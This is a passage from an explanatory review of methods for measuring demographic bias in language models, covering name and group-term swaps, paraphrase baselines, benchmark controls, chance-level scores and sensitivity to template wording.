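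*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* compares only the direction of differences. For each word whose probability changed significantly when the patient was described as belonging to another group instead of as a white man, it checked whether the word's frequency in that group's notes differed in the same direction. Of the 32 changes, 11 matched the notes and 21 went in the opposite direction, including 12 of the 15 for Black patients. For example, "refused" appeared 15.4 times per 10,000 words in Black patients' notes and 7.8 times in white patients' notes, yet the model gave it a lower probability for Black women than for white men.

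The audit calls these contradictions "bias amplification", although they reverse associations rather than amplify them. Its method would also classify an association that is five times too strong, like the one for HIV, as reflection rather than amplification.

The word counts are also a weakness. The rates for Hispanic patients are all multiples of about 4.17, and those for Asian patients are all multiples of about 4.76. This suggests that the samples were so small that a single occurrence changed the rate by that much. If so, the Hispanic rate for "agitated" comes from one occurrence. The rates for "agitated" were 4.62 for Black patients and 4.38 for white patients, and that tiny gap was enough for two of the model's results to count as contradictions. The audit also compares overall word frequencies, not frequencies in similar sentences. Its conclusion that most of the bias comes from the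 model rather than the notes is therefore poorly supported, although the gap for "refused" is large enough to take more seriously.

Suppose a model did match the notes and gave "refused" twice the probability for Black patients. It would be an accurate model of how this hospital's clinicians write, which would justify using it for a historical study of medical records. The frequency alone doesn't show why clinicians wrote "refused" more often for Black patients. These patients may have turned down treatment more often, they may have had better reasons to, or clinicians may have described the same conduct more harshly. None of these explanations shows that the patient in a particular sentence refused anything. The audit cites an experiment in which the wording of medical records influenced doctors' attitudes and treatment decisions. A program that drafted notes with the hospital's past frequencies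 could therefore pass an old prejudice on to the next doctor.

A match with the training text explains where a model's association came from, but it justifies the association only if that text is the right standard for the task, which has to be argued separately. For a diagnosis, the better standard is how common the disease is among the patients the model will serve, and one hospital's intensive care notes may be a poor guide to that.

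A difference that contradicts the training text is not necessarily harmful either. Making "refused" less likely might spare Black women a loaded word. The audit describes it as part of a pattern that denies Black patients an active role, since the model also made "requested" and "agreed" less likely for them. That is a specific claim of harm that readers can assess. The audit is less convincing on "agitated", which the model made less likely for Black patients and more likely for Hispanic and Asian men. It describes the two shifts together as demeaning, but if a shift in either direction counts as demeaning, the claim of harm adds nothing to the observation that the output changed.

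## Whether the swap changes only the group

To infer bias from a descriptor swap, a tester has to assume that the swap changed the person's group and nothing else that could affect the output. But the swapped word or phrase can convey several things at once. Replacing "Katie" with "Mildred" suggests someone decades older, and replacing it with "Fatima" suggests a different religion as well as a different ethnicity. A model's output may also change because the new phrase is unusual, or simply because the wording changed.

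### What names and group terms convey besides the group

American parents of different generations, incomes and religions tend to choose different names, so lists of typically Black and typically white names can also differ in all these respects. Bhetwal and colleagues found that models respond to a name's age and popularity. Testers can match names on popularity and typical year of birth, but matching them on class is harder because race and income are correlated among the people who have the names.

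Some groups have no suitable names. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) notes that there is no established list of non-binary first names that also signal race, and instead uses names that are unisex within each cultural tradition. But a unisex name does not indicate to a model that the person is non-binary.

Terms that name a group directly can also differ in several ways. Esiobu and colleagues filled their templates with phrases such as "blue-collar grandfather" and "disabled parent", which differ in class, disability, gender and age. Comparing two single phrases cannot separate these influences, but averaging over many combinations can. Terms also differ in how often they appear in a model's training data, so Esiobu and colleagues counted demographic words in several training datasets to see whether the counts were related to the models' biases.

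The choice between names and group terms affects the result. *Moral Safety in LLMs* measures net decision bias, which is the percentage of decisions in favour of a group minus the percentage against it, averaged over the groups. For most models, this bias was smaller when the prompt gave people names typical of a culture than when it stated their group.

One possible reason is that the model links a name to a group only with some probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model rates Black applicants 10 points lower than white ones, and treats "Latisha" as 80% likely to be Black and "Katie" as 10% likely. The average difference between the two names would be 10 × (0.8 − 0.1), or 7 points, so names would understate the bias. An explicit label, however, may trigger cautious answers that the model learned to give to openly racial questions, and few people state their race when they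 ask for advice.

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared four cues to a user's race or gender: a first name, an explicit label, an earlier conversation with a user from the group, and a rewrite in African American Vernacular English, a dialect that many but not all Black Americans speak. They tested three models, including GPT-5.2, on 14.8 million prompts in which users asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request, or whether someone had broken the law. The right answer never depended on race or gender.

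For each question, Tonneau and colleagues calculated how far a cue moved the model's average answer from its answer without a cue. They then correlated these shifts across questions:

| Cues compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same race, names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Same race, conversations from different collections | 0.92 |
| Same race, names and explicit labels | 0.84 |
| Same race, conversations and other cues | 0.70 |
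| Same race, dialect and other cues | 0.49 |
| Different races, same kind of cue | 0.98 |

If every cue measured the same reaction to race, the correlations within a race would all be near 1 and the correlation between races would be lower. Instead, changing the kind of cue made more difference than changing the race. The shifts for Black names and white names had a correlation of about 0.99, so most of the shift probably came from giving the model any name at all. The 0.99 correlation between different lists of names is therefore weak evidence that the lists convey race equally well.

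A high correlation does not rule out racial bias. If every Black name lowered the recommended salary by the same $2,000, the correlation would not change. Tonneau and colleagues therefore also compared the average outcomes for Black and white users. Dialect and explicit labels often produced a gap, but names and earlier conversations produced little or none, so a tester who used only names would have concluded that race hardly mattered. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some cues made a favourable answer more likely for Black users and others made it less likely.

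### When the text names the default group

Even a well-chosen group term can make a sentence unusual. Writers tend to mention a person's group only when it departs from what they assume is the default, a habit that linguists call markedness. They write "female CEO" for a woman but usually just "CEO" for a man, and American writers mention that someone is white less often than they mention that someone is Black. A swap test needs a descriptor in every version, so it produces phrases like "a white CEO" that people seldom write.

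Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, obtained results that seem to show bias against white people. They had models classify template sentences as positive, neutral or negative, and varied the race among six groups. They used three sets of templates:

| Set | Example | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "It was a splendid show of ___ heritage." | 3,300, a third of each sentiment |
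| NS-Prompts | "A ___ cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons." | 48,840, all neutral |
| Regard | "___ was a pimp." | 5,555, of mixed sentiment |

They fine-tuned models from the RoBERTa, OPT, Llama and Mistral families on a separate collection of sentences labelled by sentiment. To check whether fine-tuning was responsible for the results, they also prompted six models to classify the Amazon sentences without it. Their measure is a group's false positive rate minus the average of all the groups' rates:

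$$\text{gap}_g=\text{FPR}_g-\overline{\text{FPR}}$$

They calculated this gap for two kinds of error. The negative-sentiment rate is the share of positive and neutral sentences that the model labels negative, and the positive-sentiment rate is the share of neutral and negative sentences that it labels positive. The gap shows which group each difference affects and in which direction, unlike the false positive equality difference, which adds up absolute differences.

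On the Amazon templates, most of the fine-tuned models misread sentences about white people as negative significantly more often than average, and all of them misread such sentences as positive less often than average. The Regard templates gave similar but smaller gaps. The prompted models also tended to misread sentences about both white and African-American people as negative, so fine-tuning was not the cause.

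Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest that the word "white" makes a sentence unlike the text the models learned from, and that the models make more errors as a result. They do not believe that the models are prejudiced against white people. To test this conjecture directly, they would have to train a large model from scratch on text that marked all groups consistently. As indirect support, they report similar patterns for "heterosexual" and for male terms, though the patterns for male terms were significant less often. Writers usually leave these groups unstated too.

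Similar results had appeared before. The paper's 2024 version, *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models* (Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues), notes that GPT-3's text about white people had lower sentiment than its text about most other groups, and that the model Gopher tended to classify text about Black, white and Muslim people as toxic.

The direction of the errors does not fit the conjecture well. If the phrases were merely unfamiliar, both kinds of error should become more common, but the models classified white sentences as positive less often than average. A learned association would explain this better. Since writers seldom mention that someone is white, the texts that do may often be about racism or racial conflict. Markedness would still be the underlying cause, but the models would have learned a negative association with the word "white".

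The swap also changes what some templates mean. Many readers would see "a splendid show of white heritage" as a sign of white nationalism, so a model that labels it negative may have understood it correctly. The job descriptions in NS-Prompts avoid this problem. RoBERTa and Llama 2 labeled the descriptions of white people negative more often than average. The other models labeled them negative at close to the average rate and positive less often than average. Every sentence in this set is neutral, so these other models were more accurate about white people than about other groups.

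The finding may also depend on the single word "white". The number of sentences per group suggests that the templates used one adjective for white people, two for African Americans and three for American Indians. "White" is also a colour, and its non-racial uses could affect the result.

Sentences about African Americans often showed the same pattern of errors. Writers commonly mention that someone is Black, so markedness cannot easily explain both results. The two results look alike, so anyone who attributes one to prejudice and the other to unusual wording is relying on prior knowledge of society.

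Kohankhaki and colleagues propose adding a version that mentions no race. Suppose a model misclassifies 5% of sentences about "a CEO" as negative, 9% about "a white CEO" and 12% about "a Black CEO". Comparing only the first and last would show a gap of 7 points, but 4 of those points also appear when the CEO is white. The audit of emergency police dispatch compared "a Black man" with no racial description, so its results for race include any effect of mentioning race at all.

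The version that doesn't mention race is an imperfect reference, because "a CEO" does not refer only to white people, and mentioning race may affect the model differently for each group. Testers can avoid phrases that name a group by using real texts and learning the writer's group from records or from the writer, but then they can't control what else differs between the texts.

### Comparing a swap with a paraphrase

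Language models often change their answers after edits that should not matter, so a swap may change an answer simply because it changes the text. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) explain this problem in terms of causal inference. A tester who wants to know the effect of a patient's gender can only edit words, and can do so in many ways, such as changing the pronouns or stating the gender outright. If the model reacts differently to each version, "the effect of gender" has no single value. Yang and colleagues also call each edit a compound treatment, because it changes the gender along with particular words, their frequencies and their grammatical links.

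They therefore compare each swap with a baseline edit that should not affect the answer. A language model makes this edit by paraphrasing the original text, changing about the same share of tokens as the swap. In one medical question, the gender swap changed 1 of 58 tokens, so the paraphrase also changed one, turning "a somewhat intense ache" into "a fairly intense ache".

The edits being compared have to be the same length because longer edits have larger effects. The small version of Llama 3.1 reversed 6% of its answers about whether patients could look after themselves at home when paraphrases changed 5% of the tokens, and 14% when they changed 60%.

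The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of questions for which the answer changes. It misses changes in the model's confidence, so Yang and colleagues also use the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the probabilities P and Q that the model gives the possible answers before and after an edit:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_k P_k\log_2\frac{P_k}{M_k}+\frac12\sum_k Q_k\log_2\frac{Q_k}{M_k},\qquad M=\frac{P+Q}{2}$$

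It is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when the two sets of possible answers do not overlap. For each question i, with original text $p_i$, swapped text $p_i'$ and paraphrase $p_i''$, they calculate

$$\Delta_i=\text{JSD}(p_i,p_i')-\text{JSD}(p_i,p_i'')$$

A one-sided paired t-test then checks whether the average difference is above zero. Pairing compares each question with itself, which matters because some questions are much easier to disturb than others.

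Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95. The swap lowers it to 0.85, a divergence of 0.021, and the paraphrase lowers it to 0.90, a divergence of 0.007. The two divergences differ by 0.014, although neither edit changes the answer.

Yang and colleagues first tested two models on 919 questions about diagnosis from a medical exam, after removing those for which gender was clinically relevant. The models were smaller ones trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1:

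| Model | Flipped by gender swap | Flipped by paraphrase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.272 |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.038 |

In the smaller model, the swap changed about seven more answers than the paraphrase did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without the paraphrase baseline, a tester might have reported that gender changed nearly 15% of the diagnoses. The larger model was more stable overall, but the gender swap changed about 13 more answers than the paraphrase did. Divergence showed the same pattern, with a p-value of 0.285 for the smaller model and 0.016 for the larger one.

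### A re-analysis of medical decisions

Yang and colleagues then re-examined MedPerturb, a study that had concluded that gender and writing style influenced models' medical decisions more than those of human experts. The study uses 100 patient descriptions and three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient needs to visit a clinic. One edit swaps the patient's gender, another removes it, and the other two make the writing more hesitant or more expressive.

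Four edits, three questions, five measures and two versions of Llama 3.1 gave 120 tests. Only five were significant after correction for multiple testing, and all five were for expressive writing in the smaller model. None of the tests of gender was significant.

The 120 tests cover 24 comparisons, each measured in five ways, and the five significant results come from two of these comparisons. Those results may be somewhat exaggerated, because expressive rewrites changed so much text that the paraphrases often could not match them, which made the baseline easier to exceed. This problem hardly affects the gender results, since 98% of their paraphrases were within half a percentage point of the intended length.

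The sample was small, however, and some questions nearly always had the same answer. The smaller model output "yes" for 99 of the 100 questions about whether the patient needed tests or a specialist. With so little variation, a modest effect might not have shown up in the flip rates, although this affects divergence less.

A more common control, asking the same question repeatedly and measuring how much the answers vary, was not strict enough. In 14 of the 24 comparisons, including two gender swaps in the larger model, the edit changed the answers more than repetition did. Twelve of those 14 were not significant against the paraphrase baseline. But the two controls use different statistics, so the paraphrases may not account for the whole drop from 14 to two.

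To check that their method could detect a real effect, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male. The answer changed in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one, far above the baseline. As expected, making the patient a year older instead had almost no effect on the answers.

### Why the direction of a change matters

A model that misses a woman's illness because her notes say "she" harms her, even if a harmless rewording could have caused the same mistake. Comparing the swap with a paraphrase still helps developers choose a remedy, since a model that reacts to every edit needs to become more stable in general. Yang and colleagues also warn that a result no larger than the paraphrase baseline does not prove that the swap has no effect. A paraphrase can alter the meaning slightly, which raises the baseline.

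Measures such as the flip rate and divergence also ignore the direction of a change, so they can miss unfair treatment of a group. Suppose a model decides 1,000 loan applications from men, and a paraphrase and a swap to female each change 150 of the decisions. The paraphrase turns 75 approvals into refusals and 75 refusals into approvals. The swap turns 110 approvals into refusals and 40 refusals into approvals. The flip rate is 15% for both, but the swap leaves women with 70 fewer approvals than men.

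Yang and colleagues did measure direction in a test on professional biographies, in which a model had to decide whether each person was a professor or a nurse. They changed the gender throughout each biography and fitted the regression

$$\Delta_i=\beta d_i+\varepsilon_i$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the log-odds of "professor" for the swapped biography minus that for the baseline, and $\varepsilon_i$ is random error. The variable $d_i$ is +1 for a change from male to female and −1 for the reverse. If β is negative, presenting the person as a woman makes "professor" less likely.

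With 4,472 biographies, β was about −0.52 for the smaller version of Qwen3 and −0.49 for the larger one, and chance could not plausibly explain either. If the two professions were equally likely, a shift of −0.5 would lower the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%. But the models were so confident about most biographies that the swap changed the larger model's answer only about 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did. The shift could matter more for people whose biographies fit both professions.

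Their re-analysis of DiscrimEval, a set of 70 decisions about people of different ages, races and genders, is less convincing because it did not test the direction of the changes. Describing a person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00 in the larger version of Llama 3.1, twice the size of the effect for biographies. Yet none of the 14 comparisons between groups was significant against the paraphrase baseline. The tests checked only whether the swap changed the model's probabilities more than a paraphrase did. An average shift of 1.00 in one direction could still be a real group difference if the paraphrases raised and lowered the log-odds equally.

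The effects of paraphrases do not always cancel out in this way, so tests of direction need a baseline too. In a re-analysis of GPT-2 Large's decisions about pain treatment, 5 of 28 comparisons between groups were significant. For four of the five, the matching paraphrase also significantly changed the average probability of refusing treatment. That alone does not rule out an effect of the group, since both effects could be real and differ in size. But in a direct regression with a paraphrase as the baseline, neither Black nor Asian patients fared significantly worse than white patients.

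When a model returns only text, testers cannot calculate divergence. They can still compare its answers and see the direction of any change, but they need more data to detect a small effect.

### Control sentences for StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs need another kind of control. A model may assign a higher probability to StereoSet's stereotyped word whichever group the sentence is about. If it assigns a higher probability to "All women are lazy" than to "All women are diligent", the reason may be that "lazy" was more common in its training data.

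Pikuliak, Beňová and Bachratý (2023), in *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures*, repeated StereoSet items with a different group. They rewrote 250 gender items by hand, changing women to men or the reverse, and made a filtered version without the 103 items whose stereotype was not really about gender. For race and profession, a program replaced the group with ten others chosen at random. They also wrote 142 Slovak items about the stereotype that men are more competent than women.

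For an item with template t, they calculated how strongly the model prefers the stereotyped word $w_s$ to the anti-stereotyped word $w_a$:

$$ss=\log p(w_s,t)-\log p(w_a,t)$$

The table gives results for RoBERTa and, in the last row, a Slovak model of the same kind. The false positive rate is the share of items with a stereotyped preference where that preference was even stronger for the control group.

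| Items | Stereotyped word preferred, original | Stereotyped word preferred, control | Correlation of scores | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 71% | 64% | 0.95 | 39% |
| Gender, filtered | 68% | 60% | 0.96 | 35% |
| Race | 61% | 58% | 0.92 | 43% |
| Slovak gender | 81% | 78% | 0.97 | 47% |

For professions, the correlation was 0.88 and the false positive rate was 30%. Most of StereoSet's score therefore depends on the words and the rest of the sentence. The proper baseline for a gender score of 71% is the 64% that the same model scores when the group is different, rather than the ideal of 50%.

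Word frequency explains part of this. Pikuliak and colleagues found that the models' preferences correlated with the words' relative frequencies in Google Books, at 0.41 for gender, 0.36 for race and 0.28 for profession. Frequency therefore accounts for roughly 17%, 13% and 8% of the variation in the scores (the squared correlations), so other features of the words and sentences must also matter.

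CrowS-Pairs already compares two groups, so its controls keep the groups and change the statement. For a pair like "Women are really weak" and "Men are really weak", the control replaces "weak" with "strong". If the stereotype determines which sentence the model prefers, the preference should weaken or reverse in the control. But the scores of original and control pairs were strongly correlated, at 0.87 when Pikuliak and colleagues negated the statements and 0.76 when they replaced key words. Negation barely changed the average score, perhaps partly because models of this size handle negation poorly, so "weak" and "not weak" affect them similarly.

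These controls do not show that the models are unbiased. Pikuliak and colleagues subtracted the control score from the original score for each StereoSet item:

$$f=ss_{\text{original}}-ss_{\text{control}}$$

The average was positive for every set of items, and significantly so for all but the Slovak set. In the filtered gender items, the average preference for the stereotyped word was 0.73 for the original group and 0.51 for the control group. So about 70% of the apparent bias also appeared for the control group, and the difference of 0.22 is better evidence of a stereotype.

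The correction also changes which items show bias. For the gender items, f and the original score agreed on the direction in only 56% of cases, so a developer who used the original score to find problematic sentences would often pick the wrong ones. Control groups can cause errors too. A randomly chosen nationality may be subject to the same stereotype, and subtracting its score would then hide a real bias.

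### Scores that chance alone can produce

Random variation pushes scores that ignore direction above zero. Sun (2026), in *From Language to Country to Valence*, calculates how large this effect can be. Sun asked six models to choose between a stereotyped and a counter-stereotyped way of completing Reddit posts in four languages, and repeated each question ten times. If a model makes k choices and X of them are stereotyped, the score is

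$$B=\frac{2\,|X-k/2|}{k}$$

A five-to-five split scores 0, and ten identical choices score 1. A model that chose by fair coin flip would have no preference, but it would split five to five only about a quarter of the time. Its average score would be 63/256, or about 0.246.

For an even number of repetitions, the average simplifies to

$$E[B]=\binom{k}{k/2}\Big/2^k$$

This chance level falls to 0.144 with 30 repetitions and 0.080 with 100. Two studies that use different numbers of repetitions can therefore report different scores for the same unbiased model.

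Sun tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and three smaller open models. Each model had one score in each of the four languages, averaged over gender, race and religion. Of the 12 scores for the first three models, 11 were below 0.246, while all 12 for the open models were above it. A reader who took zero as the unbiased score would have seen some bias in every model.

Scores below the chance level also need an explanation, because they mean the choices were more evenly split than coin flips would be. The models may have tended to choose an answer by its position. Sun varied which answer came first, so a model that always chose the first one would pick the stereotyped answer about half the time and get a low score regardless of the answers' content.

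High scores are also ambiguous, because ten stereotyped choices and ten counter-stereotyped ones both score 1. A signed score, such as the share of stereotyped choices minus one half, would average zero for a model that chose at random and show the direction of any preference. Opposite preferences could cancel out in the signed score, so a tester would need to report both scores, along with the chance level for the unsigned one.

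## How far the result depends on the wording of the template

A measure is reliable if changing something irrelevant to what it measures has little effect on its results. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kilograms in one corner of the room and 55 in another is unreliable, so a single reading from it is worth very little. A reliable scale can still be wrong, for instance by showing five kilograms too much in every corner.

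Rewording a template without changing its meaning should have little effect on the bias a probe measures. "The situation makes ___ feel angry" and "___ is feeling angry due to the situation" mean the same thing, so replacing "my son" with "my daughter" should change the score by about the same amount in both. The rewording may raise or lower every score, as long as the gap between the groups stays about the same. In this test, the tester rewords both versions of a sentence, whereas Yang and colleagues compared a swap with a paraphrase of one version.

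### Reworded templates in four tasks

Seshadri and colleagues rewrote templates from earlier studies by hand, changing the tense, the punctuation or a word, or turning active sentences into passive ones. A small group of specialists voted on which rewordings to keep. They tested the base version of RoBERTa, fine-tuned for every task except filling in missing words.

For sentiment analysis, they wrote 40 rewordings of seven templates from Kiritchenko and Mohammad's collection. They used a t-test for each template to check whether the model rated sentences about men or women as significantly more positive. Thirteen of the 40 rewordings changed the result. Nine removed a significant lean towards men, three introduced one, and one switched the lean from men to women.

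Rewording a template can change whether its result is statistically significant without changing the result much. A p-value of 0.04 counts as significant and one of 0.06 does not, though the measured gaps may be nearly equal. Six of the seven original templates leaned male, and only one of their 35 rewordings leaned significantly female, so the direction was fairly stable. Some rewordings also changed the meaning, such as one that turned a sentence about how a person feels into "___ is dealing with a ___ situation", which needs different emotion words.

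The direction was much less stable in inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. "A doctor bought a bagel" leaves open whether a man bought one, so the right answer is "neutral". The gender gap is the share of neutral answers for female words minus the share for male words. It was −0.114 with the original active template and 0.175 with a passive one ("A bagel was bought by a doctor"), so changing the template reversed which gender the model seemed to treat worse. The original benchmark's two million sentence pairs all use the active template, so their number does not make the result less dependent on that wording.

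For toxicity, Seshadri and colleagues used the false positive and false negative equality differences, which measure how much groups differ in false positives and in false negatives (missed toxic sentences). With the original template, "Being ___ is ___", the groups differed more in false positives (3.71) than in false negatives (1.91). After the template was reworded, they differed more in false negatives (3.42) than in false positives (1.66).

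### Why percentage changes can mislead

Seshadri and colleagues report changes ranging from an 81% reduction to a 162% increase. The table lists these percentages beside the scores. The figures for the reworded templates are averages over all the rewordings.

| Measure | Original | Reworded | Change in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, gap in the probability of "neutral" | −0.037 | 0.007 | −81% |
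| Inference, gap in the share of neutral answers | −0.114 | 0.028 | −75% |
| Toxicity, differences in false alarms | 7.69 | 5.78 | −25% |
| Toxicity, differences in misses | 1.22 | 2.77 | +127% |
| Word filling, positive traits tied to men | 21.74% | 52.50% | +141% |
| Word filling, negative traits tied to men | 21.10% | 55.27% | +162% |

A percentage change depends on the starting value, so a small score can double without changing much. The 127% rise in the toxicity rows is an increase of 1.55, which is smaller than the 1.91 decrease behind the 25% fall above it. The 81% reduction is a change of only 0.044, and the percentage doesn't show that the sign also changed. Averages can leave out even more. In the second row, the passive template alone gave a gap of 0.175, but the average of 0.028 makes the gap look nearly gone.

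In word filling, the wording of the template has a large effect. With Kurita and colleagues' log probability score, the share of positive traits tied to men was 21.74% with "is", 66.52% with "was" and 6.09% with "can be described as". The shares for negative traits were 21.10%, 70.96% and 2.74%. As in Kurita and colleagues' results for BERT, the positive and negative shares were close for each wording, so the wording mainly shifted the model's general lean towards men or women. If most traits score close to zero, a slight shift can change which gender many of them are tied to.

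### Rebuilding two benchmarks

In *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022) tested more models on fewer tasks. One of their two benchmarks, WinoGender, has sentences with two people and a pronoun, such as one in which an engineer tells a client that "he" must pay on time in future. The bias score is the percentage of sentence pairs in which the model links the pronoun to a different person when "he" is changed to "she". Selvam and colleagues replaced words in the sentences with synonyms, or added a clause or a description such as "who was cruel".

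| Model | Original | Synonyms | Description after the occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpanBERT | 5.83 | 7.92 | 4.92 |
| UnifiedQA small | 5.83 | 7.50 | 5.37 |
| Longformer | 9.16 | 12.08 | 9.75 |
| UnifiedQA large | 15.41 | 15.83 | 25.45 |
| UnifiedQA base | 16.66 | 17.92 | 15.57 |

Substituting synonyms, the mildest change, raised every score by less than three points and kept the models in the same order, apart from breaking a tie. Adding descriptions raised the large UnifiedQA's score by ten points and made it by far the most biased of the five models. But some of the descriptions, such as "beautiful", "gentle" and "aggressive", have gender associations, so part of that rise may be a response to a stereotype rather than to a harmless edit. The original ranking was also fragile. The percentages imply 240 sentence pairs, so only three pairs separated the base and large versions of UnifiedQA.

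The other benchmark, BiasNLI, is the inference test that Seshadri and colleagues used. Its score is the percentage of neutral answers, and a higher score means less bias. When Selvam and colleagues negated the verbs ("The doctor did not buy a bagel"), an older model based on ELMo fell from 41.64% to 13.40%, while a small version of RoBERTa rose from 51.32% to 62.63%. On this scale the ELMo model's fall is an increase in bias, although the paper describes it as a reduction. The ELMo model also fell below another RoBERTa model that it had outscored by 26 points.

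This score counts every answer other than "neutral" as bias and does not compare men with women, so a model that handles negation badly gets a worse score whether or not it has gender stereotypes. Selvam and colleagues similarly observe that such benchmarks assume a near-perfect understanding of language.

### Natural sentences in place of templates

If short artificial sentences cause the instability, sentences that people have written might avoid it. Alnegheimish, Guo and Sun (2022), in *Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models*, collected Wikipedia sentences about 893 professions and shortened them so that a pronoun could come next, as in "A tailor is a person who makes, repairs, or alters clothing professionally, where". They used four sizes of GPT-2 to compare these sentences with 17 templates such as "The tailor said that".

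The average gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she" was 0.142 to 0.175 with the templates and 0.038 to 0.060 with the Wikipedia sentences. Much of the gap in the templates remained when "the person" replaced the profession. In the large version of GPT-2, it fell from 0.175 to 0.131. Alnegheimish and colleagues infer that a short template mostly brings out the model's default pronoun.

The Wikipedia sentences are harder to check in this way because replacing "tailor" with "person" leaves the description of the work in place, so the sentence still identifies the job. The smaller gap may also arise because both pronouns are less likely in the Wikipedia sentences. Among the templates, "The ___ wanted that" had a gap of 0.006 and "The ___ slept because" had one of 0.132, yet "he" was about twice as likely as "she" in both. Neither pronoun is likely after "wanted that", so the difference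 between their probabilities has to be small. A ratio would have been more stable here than a difference. Alnegheimish and colleagues sensibly decline to call either kind of sentence more accurate.

### The words that fill the blanks

Testers also choose the lists of words that represent a concept. For *Bad Seeds* (2021), Antoniak and Mimno gathered 178 such lists from 18 well-known papers on measuring bias. Some lists already contain the association they are meant to detect. One list for domestic work includes "mom" and "mum", so using it to measure a link between women and housework is partly circular. Two lists of surnames, one meant to represent Black Americans and the other white Americans, both contain "Harris" and "Robinson".

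Antoniak and Mimno tested how much the choice of words matters by training static embeddings on book reviews and measuring how close six published lists of female words lay to unpleasant words. One list had general words such as "woman" and "she", while another had words such as "nanny" and "socialite". The lists gave similar results for reviews of romance novels but widely varying results for reviews of history and biography. A researcher would find a large difference between the genres or none, depending on the list. Antoniak and Mimno expect the same of contextual models, which they did not test. A permutation test cannot reveal the problem, because it only regroups the words already chosen.

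### Equivalent questions to chat models

Current chat models still change their answers when a tester rewords a question, but they also change some when the tester repeats it word for word. Gan, Dong and Li (2026) separated the two effects in *BiAxisBias*. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether they agreed with 200 stereotyped statements, using five equivalent questions such as "Do you agree with this statement?" and "Is this a statement you agree with?" In 17.1% of model-statement pairs, at least one wording produced a different answer.

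Five attempts offer more chances for a change than one repetition, so Gan and colleagues also compared equal numbers of attempts on a subset. Three different wordings produced a change in 10.5% of cases, and asking the same question three times did so in 6.3%. About 60% of the instability would therefore have appeared without any rewording. The remaining four-point difference is uncertain, because its 95% interval excludes zero for these eight models but includes zero when the calculation allows for the choice of models.

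The models' overall bias scores still varied by 5 to 14 percentage points between wordings. Their ranking was more stable. One model came first under every wording, and most of the changes were in the middle, where Claude ranged from third to sixth. *BanglaBBQ* (2026), which tests for stereotypes about groups in Bangladesh, found a similar result with three wordings. GPT-4.1-mini's score in English ranged from 0.264 to 0.475, and every model's score stayed positive. But in Bangla, Qwen3-8B went from the least biased of three models to the most biased, though a change in the software that ran the model may have contributed.

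Other studies report larger effects, but they change more than the wording. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) asked six open models for the word, or the "gendered pronoun", that came to mind for a physical trait. Mentioning gender or adding an instruction moved probability from "he" towards "they". Similar edits to two published benchmarks shifted their scores and sometimes reversed them. Gao and Kreiss suggest that models may have learned to respond differently to text that resembles a bias test, without any awareness of being tested. But asking for a gendered pronoun is a different question from asking for a word, so a different answer does not by itself make the measure unreliable.

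The result also depends on whether the template asks about one person or two. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, contrast "Should the school hire Mary?" with a forced choice between Mary and James. In one set of scenarios where being chosen is an advantage, Llama 3.1 70B showed no gender gap when it judged people one at a time, but picked the woman about 88% of the time when it had to choose. A model that answers "yes" for everyone can still favor one gender, and only the forced choice reveals this. Both results are correct, and which one matters depends on whether the model will assess applicants one at a time or rank them.

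### When a new wording produces refusals

Chat models can also decline to answer, and the wording affects how often they do. In November 2026, Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Locating*, tested models that assign probabilities to a fixed list of labels instead of writing text. One task was to rate the average intelligence of the residents of 500 places around the world. The researchers correlated the ratings with infant mortality, so a negative correlation means lower ratings for poorer places. These are the results when the models saw only a place's coordinates:

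| Wording | Correlation, Jev-1.14 | Correlation, GPT-6 Luna | Refusals, GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.75 | −0.48 | 10% |
| Reworded introduction | −0.75 | −0.41 | 4% |
| Paraphrased topic | −0.73 | −0.58 | 0% |
| Scale from 1 to 5 | −0.72 | −0.21 | 17% |
| Reversed scale | −0.76 | −0.49 | 61% |

Jev never refused, and its bias hardly changed. Its result for the reversed scale, where a low number meant high intelligence, is less certain than the others because Jev failed a factual control question with that scale. GPT-6 Luna's refusals rose from 10% to 61% with the reversed scale but fell when Wongso and colleagues changed only the words. The jump is therefore an effect of the answer format and doesn't show that any paraphrase can cause mass refusals.

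Refusals can make a biased model look fair. The study's bias score multiplies the correlation by the spread of the ratings and by the square of the share of questions answered. By that formula, GPT-6 Luna's score shrinks from about −0.039 with the original wording to −0.010 with the reversed scale, although the correlation is the same. The 39% of places it rated may differ from the ones it refused, so the two correlations are not strictly comparable.

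### Averaging over wordings

A defender of these probes can reply that the variation is a real property of the model. Users phrase their requests in many ways, and no single wording is the correct one. If "he" is more likely after one phrase and "she" after another, an accurate description of the model should include both results. On this view, the tester should average over many wordings or report the whole distribution. Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki (2024), in *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations*, found that the ranking of models fluctuated with the prompt and recommend using diverse prompts. Gao and Kreiss add that testers should report the range of results.

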